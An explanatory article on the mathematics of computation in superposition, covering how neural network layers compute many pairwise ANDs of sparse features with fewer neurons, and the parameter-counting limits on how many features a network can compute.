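# The theory of computation in superposition, and who can make a living from it

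## What does it mean for a network to compute in superposition?

A neural network computes in superposition when it calculates more functions of its input than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many of the calculations. This works only if few of the calculations matter for any one input. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and activity which algorithm it runs. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (2024), a set of lightly edited private notes by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, gave the first general account. Much of the later work appeared on the online forum LessWrong, whose index page for the subject, *Comp-In-Sup*, defines it as the study of how, and if, networks compute with information stored in this overlapping way.

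### Features, neurons and layers

A layer in this theory takes a list of numbers x, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. That function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU layer with weights W and biases b turns x into ReLU(Wx + b). One weighted sum together with its ReLU is a neuron, and the number of neurons, n, is the layer's width. The layer's n outputs are its activations, which together give a point in n-dimensional space.

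A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reported that this seemed to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The paper explained this by supposing that networks represent features as directions. When a feature is present, the activations shift along its direction, and when several are present, the shifts add up.

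We write m for the number of features and k for the largest number that may be active at once. Features are sparse when k is much smaller than m. This is plausibly true of text, since most sentences don't mention a dog, or a given person. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature disturbs the reading of another.

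### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give an example small enough to work by hand. Three features are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). We read a feature by multiplying the activations by its arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Multiplying an arrow by itself in this way gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −½. The table shows what happens when one, two or all three features are active with value 1.

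| Active features | Activations | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative and a ReLU removes it. With two active, both can still be identified, but at half their true value. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an input with no features, so no method could distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

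The last column uses three ReLUs, one for each feature, but the purpose of sharing is to use fewer neurons than features. The theory of computation in superposition therefore mostly uses a stricter kind of readout, a fixed linear function of the activations (a weighted sum plus a constant) that returns the feature's value to within a stated error ε on every permitted input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a looser and more common standard, under which a feature counts as represented if some flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that do not, even if the gap is arbitrarily small. The paper proves that two features can both pass the looser test while their combination "both present" fails it, even after a further layer has processed the activations.

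### How many directions fit

The overlaps are large in two dimensions but can be tiny in many dimensions, where the number of available directions can grow exponentially with the dimension n. We can show this by choosing each direction at random, tossing a coin for each coordinate to decide between +1/√n and −1/√n. The overlap of two such directions is a sum of n terms, each +1/n or −1/n at random, so most of it cancels and its typical size is 1/√n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the overlap exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds ε is less than m²e^(−nε²/2). If m is no larger than e^(nε²/4), this bound is at most 1, so at least one outcome of the coin tosses gives m directions whose overlaps all stay within ε.

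The bound grows exponentially with n. For overlaps of at most 0.2, it guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 10⁴³ in 10,000. It is weak for smaller overlaps. At 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, it guarantees only 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 that are exactly perpendicular. To support such counts, writers on superposition usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a more general result that any N points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log N while nearly preserving all the distances between them.

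Even if each pair of features overlaps only slightly, several features may be active together, and their interference adds up. If k features are active, the error in a reading can reach k times ε. Keeping it below some limit δ therefore requires ε = δ/k, which by the argument above takes about 4k² ln(m)/δ² dimensions. For a million features, ten of them active, and errors below one half, that is about 22,000 dimensions. The typical error is much smaller than this worst case, around √(k/n), because the separate contributions have random signs. Even so, Shi and colleagues describe a recent proof that any scheme with one fixed linear readout per feature needs nearly k² dimensions, at least when k is small compared with the logarithm of m. Methods from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, need only a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k).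 However, they solve a new optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer of neurons cannot do.

### The storage experiments of 2022

Training may not find these directions, even though they exist. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers had chosen. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features linearly into fewer dimensions, then tried to restore them using the same weights in reverse, a bias and a ReLU. Training penalised the squared error, more heavily for features the researchers had marked as important.

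With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

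Shi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A network that stores only one feature makes a squared error of 1 whenever the other is active, so its average error is p. A network that stores them as +1 and −1 makes an error only when both are active, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. The squared error is then 2, so the average error is 2p². Storing both features gives a lower average error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is one fiftieth as large.

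In larger models, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate small groups, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research reproduced parts of the work, though the Redwood group found that the conditions under which sharing appeared depended a good deal on the choice of nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

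### Storing a value is not computing a new one

In nearly all of these experiments, the network's task was to reproduce its input. In one harder experiment from the same paper, a network of 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 features, but the paper gives no general account of how this is possible. According to *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024), the toy model shows how to compress many variables and read them out again, but not how to calculate with them while they are compressed.

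The difference appears even with two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, that don't interfere with each other. Suppose a layer stores each on its own neuron, as an exact 0 or 1. Their AND is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. The fourth column below gives a readout's best approximation of the AND, and the last column gives the output of one additional neuron.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
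|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ | 1 |

Every linear readout of AND is off by at least ¼ in some row. For any linear function, the values in the top and bottom rows have the same sum as the values in the two middle rows. For AND, those sums are 1 and 0. The readout's errors across the four rows must therefore total at least 1, and spreading them evenly leaves an error of ¼ in each.

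An error of ¼ matters because telling ¾ from ¼ takes a threshold, a nonlinear step that uses a neuron. Without one, the information about which features belong together is lost as soon as a later layer adds things up. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni give the example of counting how many of (x₁ AND x₂) and (x₃ AND x₄) are true. The best linear approximation is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1). It returns ½ both when only x₁ and x₂ are active, where the right answer is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are active, where the right answer is 0.

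The word "computed" means something only relative to a particular method of reading. Anyone who knows x₁ and x₂ also knows their AND, and a powerful enough method could likewise read anything a network calculates, including every output of a large language model, directly from the input. The theory uses linear readouts because each neuron in the next layer starts by forming a linear function of the activations, so it can immediately use anything a linear readout can return. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni concede that they have no overwhelming case for this choice. They expect that under other reasonable definitions much the same constructions would still compute many new features, though different ones.

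A layer computes in superposition when it makes more functions available to readouts than it has neurons. The theory began with the universal AND task, which requires the AND of every pair of features at once. For 1,000 features, that would take 499,500 neurons at one neuron per pair. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many.

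### Why interpretability researchers want the theory

Every method for taking a network apart assumes something about how the parts share space. Methods that search activations for feature directions rely on the picture of storage given above, and Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would one day support the claim, for example, that a model never deliberately deceives. Analysing weights requires a picture of computation as well. Without one, *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues, circuits can look hopelessly mixed together. The theory can also suggest methods. In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the weights of the large network are the sum of the weights that serve each small task, so it may be possible to split a trained network's weights into such pieces. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead makes a case for getting as much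 as possible out of individual neurons first, given the drawbacks of learned directions.

### Notation and rates of growth

Throughout, n remains the width, m the number of features, and k the number of features active at once. The papers use different notation. Elhage and colleagues write n for features and m for dimensions, and Shi and colleagues write d for features and m for width.

Calculations larger than a single AND can be described in terms of small circuits, which are small networks embedded in a larger one. T is the number of small circuits, d is the width of each, and z is the number active on any one input. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) uses the same letters, but uses D instead of n for the width of the large network. The interesting case is Td > n, where the large network has too few neurons to give every circuit its own.

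Most results in the theory are rates of growth, and many hold only "up to logarithms", which the papers mark with a tilde. A quantity grows like n² up to logarithms if it differs from n² by at most a constant times some fixed power of log n. When n rises from a thousand to a million, n² rises a millionfold while log n only doubles, so for very wide networks the logarithms matter little. At the widths of real networks they can matter a great deal. For n = 10,000, the fourth power of the natural logarithm is about 7,200, and a capacity of n² divided by that factor is roughly 14,000, or about 1.4 functions per neuron.

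## How can one layer compute every pairwise AND with few neurons?

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni define the universal AND task in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. The input is a list of m features, each 0 or 1, of which at most k are 1. Linear readouts from a single layer of n ReLU neurons must return the AND of every pair of features to within ε. The goal is to make n as small as possible.

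Only the neurons count towards n, not the readouts. There are as many readouts as pairs, but Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni don't assume that a real network contains them all. *Compressed Computation*, which studies small trained networks on the same task, treats the readouts as a stand-in for later layers that use a large share of the ANDs.

### Why ANDs are enough

The task uses AND because every other Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, with XOR meaning "exactly one of the two":

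- x₁ OR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂)
- x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂)
- at least two of x₁, x₂, x₃ = (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₁ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) − 2(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃)

A weighted sum of linear readouts is also a linear readout, so if the ANDs and the original features are readable, a later neuron can read any weighted sum of them directly. For example, x XOR y equals x + y − 2(x AND y). The errors carry over with the same weights, so the XOR readout can contain twice the error of the AND. A function of L features may need as many as 2^L terms, which limits the method to functions of a few features.

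### Connecting neurons at random

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni use far fewer than one neuron per pair by choosing the connections at random. Each neuron independently gets a weight of 1 from each feature with probability p, and otherwise a weight of 0. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its output is one less than the number of active features it connects to, or 0 if there are none.

A neuron that connects to features 3, 8 and 41 outputs 1 when features 3 and 8 are active, but also when 8 and 41 are, so its output alone doesn't show which pair is active. The readout for features 3 and 8 therefore averages all the neurons that connect to both. These neurons' other connections are random and differ from neuron to neuron. They all give a nonzero output when features 3 and 8 are active together, but only a few do on other inputs.

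A neuron connects to both features of a given pair with probability p², so each pair has about np² such neurons. We next compute the expected readout when k features are active, the noisiest input allowed.

If both features of the pair are active, they contribute 2 to each of these neurons, and the bias reduces this to 1. Each of the k − 2 other active features adds 1 with probability p, so the expected readout is 1 + (k − 2)p.

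If only one of the two features is active, its contribution cancels the bias. Each of the k − 1 other active features adds 1 with probability p, so the expected readout is (k − 1)p when it should be 0.

If neither is active, a neuron gives a nonzero output only when it connects to at least two of the k other active features. The expected readout is kp − 1 + (1 − p)^k, where the last term corrects for neurons that connect to none of them and output 0 instead of −1. For small p this is close to k(k − 1)p²/2, which is much less than p.

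For example, m = 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. With n = 20,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and k = 3, about 50 neurons serve each pair.

| Active features in the pair | Correct value | Expected readout | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 + (k − 2)p | 1.05 |
| One | 0 | (k − 1)p | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | kp − 1 + (1 − p)^k | 0.007 |

The layer computes about 25 ANDs per neuron. Each neuron connects to about 50 features and helps read out about 1,250 pairs.

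The errors grow in proportion to kp, so p must be well below 1/k. But if p is too small, some pairs have no neuron. The chance of this for a given pair is about e^(−np²), so for all m²/2 pairs to have one, p must exceed √((2 ln m)/n), which is 0.026 in the example. Both conditions can hold only if n is well above 2k² ln m.

*Computation in Superposition*, an online overview of this mathematics, applies the two conditions to figures from a small language model that Anthropic researchers had analyzed. The model's layer had about 500 neurons and 4,000 features, with 10 to 20 of the features active at once. To keep the errors down, p must be well below 0.05 to 0.1, but for every pair to share a neuron, it must be above 0.18. No value of p meets both conditions, so this construction could not have computed all the ANDs in that layer. At p = 0.03, for example, only 36% of the pairs share at least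 one neuron.

The same neurons can also provide ANDs of three features. We add the three averages for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), then subtract the average over neurons that connect to all three features. When all three features are active, this gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. When only two are active, it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Only np³ neurons connect to all three features, or 2.5 in the example, so ANDs of more features need denser connections or a wider layer.

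This may not be superposition, because each neuron computes one function exactly, namely how far the number of active features in its group exceeds one. In the example, describing the whole layer by its connections takes about a million entries, whereas listing the neurons that serve each pair takes about 25 million. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni raise this objection themselves, and accept it when each neuron's group is a natural family, for instance if any two of its features together indicate that a picture shows a dog. If the groups are arbitrary and later layers use individual pairs, they consider the ANDs the more sensible description.

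### Every pair, on every input

The expected readouts above are averages over the random connections, but the task requires a small error for every pair on every permitted input. In the example, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose a pair and three active features that include exactly one member of the pair.

A pair with exactly 50 neurons has 100 possible connections between those neurons and the two other active features, each present with probability 0.05. On average, five are present, so the average readout is 5/50 = 0.10. If 25 are present, the readout is ½ and no longer separates true from false. The chance of 25 or more is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but among 5 × 10¹¹ combinations we should still expect about nine such failures.

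The number of neurons per pair also varies, with a standard deviation of about 7, and of the 499,500 pairs, the one with the fewest has only about 20. For that pair, 10 of 40 possible connections are enough to bring the readout to ½, and about ten choices of the two other active features do so. A layer of this size is therefore right almost all the time but still fails the task as stated, and it needs more neurons per pair to pass.

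The construction looks much worse when judged by total squared error. On an input with three active features, this error is about 140 across all 499,500 readouts, mostly from tiny errors on pairs that should read 0. A network that always outputs 0 has a total squared error of 3, one for each true AND. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni note that the usual training objective, mean squared error, can therefore favour solutions with much less superposition. They still prefer to limit each error, because later steps work only if it is clear whether a given AND is true.

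*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a requirement between these two, that every AND be correct on a typical random input. Here the features are stored in superposition, and each AND has its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 3/2. When ln k is small compared with ln m, all the outputs are correct with high probability once the stored code has more than about 8k ln m dimensions. Making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish takes 16k ln m dimensions. The figures differ because when the reading of one feature is far off, many pairs that contain it fail together, so rare bad cases add a lot to the expected number.

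### The theorem for plain inputs

Hänni and colleagues proved in August 2024 that the random construction can meet the strict requirement. For fixed k and a large number of features m, a layer of width n proportional to log⁸m/ε² can keep all its readouts within ε of the correct values on all permitted inputs. The width therefore grows more slowly than any positive power of m, while the number of ANDs grows like m².

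In the proof, p is log²m/√n, so about log⁴m neurons serve each pair. For any one input, the chance that some readout is off by more than ε falls faster than any power of 1/m. There are fewer than m^k inputs with exactly k active features, so the chance of a failure on at least one of them is far below 1. At least one choice of connections therefore works for all of them. The proof doesn't show that training would find these weights.

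The theorem is of little direct use at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant set to 1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the 5 × 10¹¹ needed for one neuron per pair. The density in the proof is also unsuitable for small layers. For 1,000 features and 20,000 neurons, it is about 0.34 (with natural logarithms), which would raise the average readout with one feature active from 0.10 to 0.67.

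The number of neurons is this large mostly because the proof tracks quantities only up to logarithmic factors and uses deliberately weak inequalities. The same construction needs fewer neurons if we set p = ε/(2k). Suppose N neurons serve a pair. The error of the pair's readout is at most the number of connections between these neurons and other active features, divided by N. There are at most kN possible connections, each present with probability p, so on average at most εN/2 are present. By Chernoff's inequality, the chance that εN or more are present is at most e^(−εN/6). There are fewer than m^(k+2) combinations of a pair and an input, so every error can be below ε at once if N exceeds 6(k + 2) ln(m)/ε.

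The layer needs about N/p² neurons, a number that grows only in proportion to log m when k and ε are fixed. For a million features, with k = 3 and ε = 0.1, about 30 million neurons are enough. This figure includes doubling the average number of neurons per pair to allow for pairs that get fewer than average. The layer is very wide, but it computes about 17,000 ANDs per neuron.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

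So far, each feature has arrived as a separate number. Inside a deep network, a layer usually receives features that earlier layers have already stored as overlapping directions. Here we assume the incoming activations also have n dimensions. The only change the construction needs is that a neuron's weights become the sum of its features' directions, instead of a weight of 1 from each feature. The neuron then receives the sum of those features' readings, and no extra layer is necessary.

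Interference makes an inactive feature read as a random error of about 1/√n instead of 0, ignoring the dependence on k. A neuron connects to about pm features, so their errors typically add up to √(pm/n). Once this sum is close to 1, interference alone gives neurons nonzero outputs. Covering every pair requires p to be at least about 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. With p at this minimum, the errors become too large when m reaches roughly n^1.5.

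To go beyond that, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni compute only a chosen list of ANDs. They give each chosen pair of features its own small random set of neurons and connect both features to all of them, so each neuron connects only to the features it helps combine. One layer can then compute about n² chosen ANDs, roughly one per weight, regardless of the total number of features.

For superposed inputs, the abstract of Hänni and colleagues gives a width of m^(2/3) up to logarithms for the universal AND, while the survey by Shi and colleagues gives √m. For a million features, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms and ε. Hänni and colleagues' theorem on a single layer with superposed inputs gives √m/ε², so the survey quotes it correctly. The exponent 2/3 comes from their theorem on deep circuits, where layers that correct errors alternate with layers that compute ANDs. The correction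 works only while m is below about n^1.5, so n must be at least about m^(2/3).

The abstract is still correct, since m^(2/3) is larger than √m and a wider layer can do anything a narrower one can. It probably reflects the calculation in the January notes, which also ends at n^1.5. The paper's brief argument for √m starts from the same change of weights. The paper then states that careful tracking of the errors gives the smaller width, but doesn't show this step in the main text. However, a separate result in the paper, on random layers, also reaches √m and goes well below it.

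### Squaring instead of ReLU

The idea behind that result came from replacing the ReLU with a neuron that squares its input. For values of 0 and 1, x₁ AND x₂ is simply the product x₁x₂, and a product is a difference of squares:

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni first compress the features into r dimensions, representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. The product of two feature readings is then a quadratic function of r coordinates. A linear readout can compute any such function from about r² squaring neurons, so the same neurons work for all pairs. With n neurons, r can be about √n, which is enough dimensions for a number of features exponential in √n.

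This is far more than the n^1.5 features that their ReLU layer could handle. The gap surprised them, because the choice of nonlinear function doesn't usually make so much difference to what a network can express. They listed the gap as an open problem.

### Random layers already contain the ANDs

Hänni and colleagues closed much of the gap by showing that a ReLU layer's weights don't need to be designed. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution and set the biases to 0. For plain inputs and a fixed number of active features, every pairwise AND can be read from such a layer to within an error of ε once its width is about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

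Each neuron has one weight from each feature in a given pair. The two weights have the same sign in about half the neurons and opposite signs in the rest. The readout subtracts the average activation of the opposite-sign neurons from that of the same-sign neurons, then rescales the result.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only the two features of the pair are active. In neurons where the two weights have the same sign, they reinforce each other, giving a large positive or negative sum. The ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, and the average activation is 0.80. In neurons where the signs are opposite, the weights partly cancel, and the average is 0.33. The difference is 0.47, which we rescale to 1. If only one of the two features is active, the sign of the other weight has no effect, so both groups average 0.40 and the difference is 0. The difference also averages 0 if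 neither is active. The remaining error is random and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons and one active feature, the typical error is about 0.025.

When k features are active, the difference between the groups shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so the correct rescaling depends on k. The full proof handles this by assuming that all input vectors have about the same length, as they do if every input has exactly k active features. Without this assumption, the construction takes three layers instead of one.

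Under this assumption, the result extends to inputs in superposition. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow like any fixed power of n, and a random layer still makes all their pairwise ANDs readable, with an error of about 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. The width needed for this task can therefore be smaller than both √m and m^(2/3).

A random layer can provide so many ANDs because the task fixes the answers in advance. The layer contains no information about which ANDs matter, and someone who knows its weights can construct a readout for any of them. This is a problem for interpretability, because researchers often train a probe, a simple readout fitted to examples, to find out whether a model represents some concept. Marks had observed that probes could recover the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features in language models. Hänni and colleagues suggest that random-looking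 weights may be enough to explain this, and conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues agree that only evidence about later computation can show that the model uses a concept. They add that the theorem constructs its readouts from the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find them.

### Pairs of features in attention

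A similar construction applies to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. An attention head scores each pair of positions by using a matrix to combine a query, provided by the activations at the current position, with a key, provided by those at the other position. The higher the score, the more information the head takes from the other position. The head builds the scoring matrix from two narrower ones with r columns each, which have about 2nr parameters in total if the activations have n dimensions.

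Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni consider a list of feature pairs, each with one feature for the query and one for the key. The score should count how many of these pairs are present. For one pair with directions f and g, we can multiply every coordinate of f by every coordinate of g to get a suitable matrix. The score is then the product of the two feature readings, which is 1 only if both features are present. For a longer list, we add the matrices of all the pairs.

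If the features don't overlap, the sum gives exact scores, but a head with r columns can usually hold only r pairs this way. To fit more, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni project the query features onto r random directions and rescale them. Each unrelated pair then adds a random error of about 1/√(nr) to the score, so a list of B pairs typically produces a total error of about √(B/(nr)). This stays below the signal of 1 until B approaches nr, or about one pair per parameter, up to logarithms and constant factors. With n = 1,000 and r = 100, a head can check 1,000 pairs with a typical error of 0.1, compared with 100 pairs if it must be exact. The method requires that no single feature appear in more than about r of the pairs.

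For some lists, a head can check for many more pairs. Suppose a single rotation turns the direction for each woman's name into the direction for her husband's name. A head that approximates this rotation can check for exponentially many couples at once. A head that looks for earlier positions with the same features as the current one can also check for exponentially many pairs. The paper takes such cases as a sign that a list of separate pairs doesn't fully describe what attention does.

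They also suggest that computing every AND in advance could be useful for attention. An earlier position must produce its key without access to later text. If its activations make all small Boolean functions of its features readable, a later query can select whichever one is relevant.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) later proved that one pair per parameter is close to the limit for arbitrary lists. Recovering an arbitrary list of B relations among m items requires r, summed over all heads in the layer, to be at least on the order of (B/n) log(m²/B). In a simplified model where the highest score among the heads decides, explicit constructions come within logarithmic factors of this bound for many kinds of list. Structured lists, such as the couples above, can be recovered with a smaller total, because the bound is for the hardest lists of a given size.

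In Adler's experiments, single trained layers went abruptly from failure to success as the total r increased, at about the point the theory predicts. Splitting the same total among several small heads also allowed more relations, even when each item had only one other item to find. With fewer relations per head, the relations interfere less with each other. The advantage persisted in a full transformer layer that used fixed word representations from the language model GPT-2.

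## How many features can a network of a given size compute?

In ordinary layers of neurons, as in attention, the number of parameters limits how many features the network can compute. Adler and Shavit proved this by counting the tasks that one network design must be able to perform, then working out how much information its parameters must contain to distinguish those tasks. They first released the paper in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026.

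### Counting tasks

Suppose a network's design is fixed and only its parameters (its weights and biases) can change. Two tasks that require different outputs for some input need different parameter settings, because a given setting always produces the same output for the same input. B bits can encode only 2^B settings, so a network that can be set to perform any of N different tasks needs at least log₂N bits of parameters.

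Adler and Shavit apply this to lists of ANDs. They take q pairs of features, and each task in the family is to output the ANDs of these pairs in a particular order. With three pairs there are six orders. Two bits can distinguish only four of them, so the network needs three bits. With q pairs there are q! orders, so it needs log₂(q!) bits, which is roughly q log₂q − 1.44q and grows like q log q. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits.

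Some orders may have settings shorter than log₂(q!) bits, but there are so few short bit strings that at most one order in 500 can have a setting more than ten bits shorter.

The same count applies if the network only moves q features to new positions. The requirement therefore comes almost entirely from sending each result to the right place, rather than from computing the ANDs. The argument also holds for any nonlinear function, including squaring, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

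### Allowing for mistakes

Real networks make mistakes, which could weaken the argument. If two tasks differ on only one input, a single setting can serve for both with only one error. Adler and Shavit therefore count only tasks that differ from each other on many inputs.

The choice of test inputs also matters. With 1,000 features and a list of 1,000 ANDs, a network that always outputs 0 is right on 99.8% of the inputs with two active features, because few of those inputs activate a pair on the list. Adler and Shavit avoid this by using only q test inputs, one for each pair on the list, so exactly one output should be 1 for each input.

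Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction δ of these inputs. If two orders differ on more than 2δ of the inputs, no setting can be accurate enough for both. Adler and Shavit pick orders one at a time, and after each pick they discard all orders too similar to it. They can pick at least ((1 − 2δ)q)! orders this way. For a million ANDs with 10% errors, the number of bits falls only from 18.5 million to 14.5 million. The number of bits still grows like q log q for any fixed δ below one half.

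### From bits to neurons

A network with L layers of n × n weights, at b bits per weight, holds about Lbn² bits. This must be at least about q log₂q. If L and b are fixed, n must grow at least like √(q log q), so q can grow at most like n²/log n.

For a width of 4,096, n² is about 16.8 million and log₂n is 12, so the formula gives 1.4 million outputs, or 341 per neuron. This assumes that the unstated constant is 1, but the true figure depends on depth and precision. One layer of one-bit weights can distinguish every ordering of at most 914,000 outputs, and two layers of 16-bit weights raise that limit to about 23 million.

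A network can store far more features than it can compute. Choosing directions by tossing coins guarantees at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions in 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.2. Doubling the width raises the limit on computing from 1.4 million to 5.2 million features, but it squares the number of directions guaranteed for storage, to about 4 × 10³⁵.

The gap is large because the two limits count different information. Stored activations only need to show which few features are active on the current input. Naming one feature out of 6 × 10¹⁷ takes 59 bits, and 4,096 activations at 16 bits each hold 65,536 bits. The weights must specify every output's place in the list, whether or not that output is active. The storage figure also leaves out whatever encodes the features and reads them back. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that papers call capacity, including these two.

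### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also show how to build a network for any list of q ANDs, provided at most two features are active at once. It uses on the order of √q log q neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. With the constant factor set to 1, the formula gives 4,096 neurons per layer for 65,536 ANDs, or 16 ANDs for each neuron in a layer. The upper limit at this width is 1.4 million ANDs, about 21 times as many. The two results differ only by logarithmic factors, which are substantial at realistic widths.

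The inputs arrive in superposition. Each feature has a small random set of neurons that output 1 when it is active, and averaging over this set approximately recovers the feature's value. Mathematically, the construction expands the n activations into a long list of feature values, combines the features, and compresses the results into n neurons again. The network never forms the long list, because expansion and compression are both linear and their matrices multiply into a single n × n weight matrix. The ReLUs therefore act on only n values.

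How the features combine depends on how many ANDs each one appears in. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it appears in at most q^(1/4) ANDs, where q is the total number of ANDs, and heavy if it appears in more. For a million ANDs, the formula gives about 20,000 neurons, and a light feature appears in at most 31 ANDs.

If both features of an AND are light, the AND gets its own channel, a random set of about 20 neurons. Both features connect to these neurons, each of which outputs 1 only if both features are active. The next weight matrix averages the channel's outputs and writes the result into a new code.

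A light feature connects to at most about 630 of the 20,000 neurons, so two unrelated light features share about 20 neurons by chance. When both are active, these neurons give false outputs. These outputs are weak and spread over many channels, but each neuron in the new code takes input from about 1,000 channels, and the false outputs it receives add up to about 1. Doubling the layer's width reduces this noise to about one eighth. If each feature appeared in ten times as many ANDs, two unrelated features would share about 2,000 neurons, and the noise would be far too large.

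Heavy features therefore use a common code, in which each feature gets one random set of about 630 neurons, regardless of which ANDs it appears in. Each AND has two inputs, so at most about 63,000 features can be heavy. Any two sets share about 20 neurons, which compute the AND of the two features, as in the universal AND construction.

The network combines the methods to compute an AND of one heavy and one light feature. The heavy feature connects to its random set of neurons, and the light one connects only to neurons in the sets of its heavy partners. This fails for features in more than √q ANDs (1,000 here), because too many light features would share the same neurons. There are at most 2,000 such features, so each can have its own input neurons. When two of them are active together, a special neuron switches off this part of the network through a large negative weight, and the part for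 pairs of heavy features provides the correct AND.

The random choices occasionally produce a network that fails. Since at most two features are active at once, the builder can test every pair and make new random choices if any output is wrong. The finished network is then correct on every permitted input.

Allowing more features to be active at once takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network and divide the features among them at random, so that for every pair of active features, at least one copy contains that pair and no other active features. For up to k active features, this multiplies the width by a factor on the order of k2^k log m. With ten active features out of a million, the width increases from 20,000 neurons to about 4 billion, far more than one per AND. In the universal AND construction, the width grows only as a fixed power of k. The two bounds therefore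 nearly match when very few features are active, but the small language model that Anthropic researchers analyzed had 10 to 20 active at once.

### Why layers can follow one another exactly

The network's outputs are only close to 0 or 1, but two ReLU steps can make them exact. The first computes y = ReLU(x − ¼), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Any x of ¼ or less becomes 0, and any x of ¾ or more becomes 1. If the noise stays within ¼, the next list of ANDs starts from exact inputs, so any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating errors.

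This is possible even though no linear readout can return exact values for more features than there are dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a lower limit for the interference. If the readout returns each feature at its true strength, the average squared interference between m features in n dimensions is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), which is close to 1/n when m is much larger than n. In 4,096 dimensions, typical interference is therefore at least about 1/64 for each active feature. Borobia and colleagues point out that deciding which features are on only requires each reading to fall on the correct side of a threshold, and this can succeed every time.

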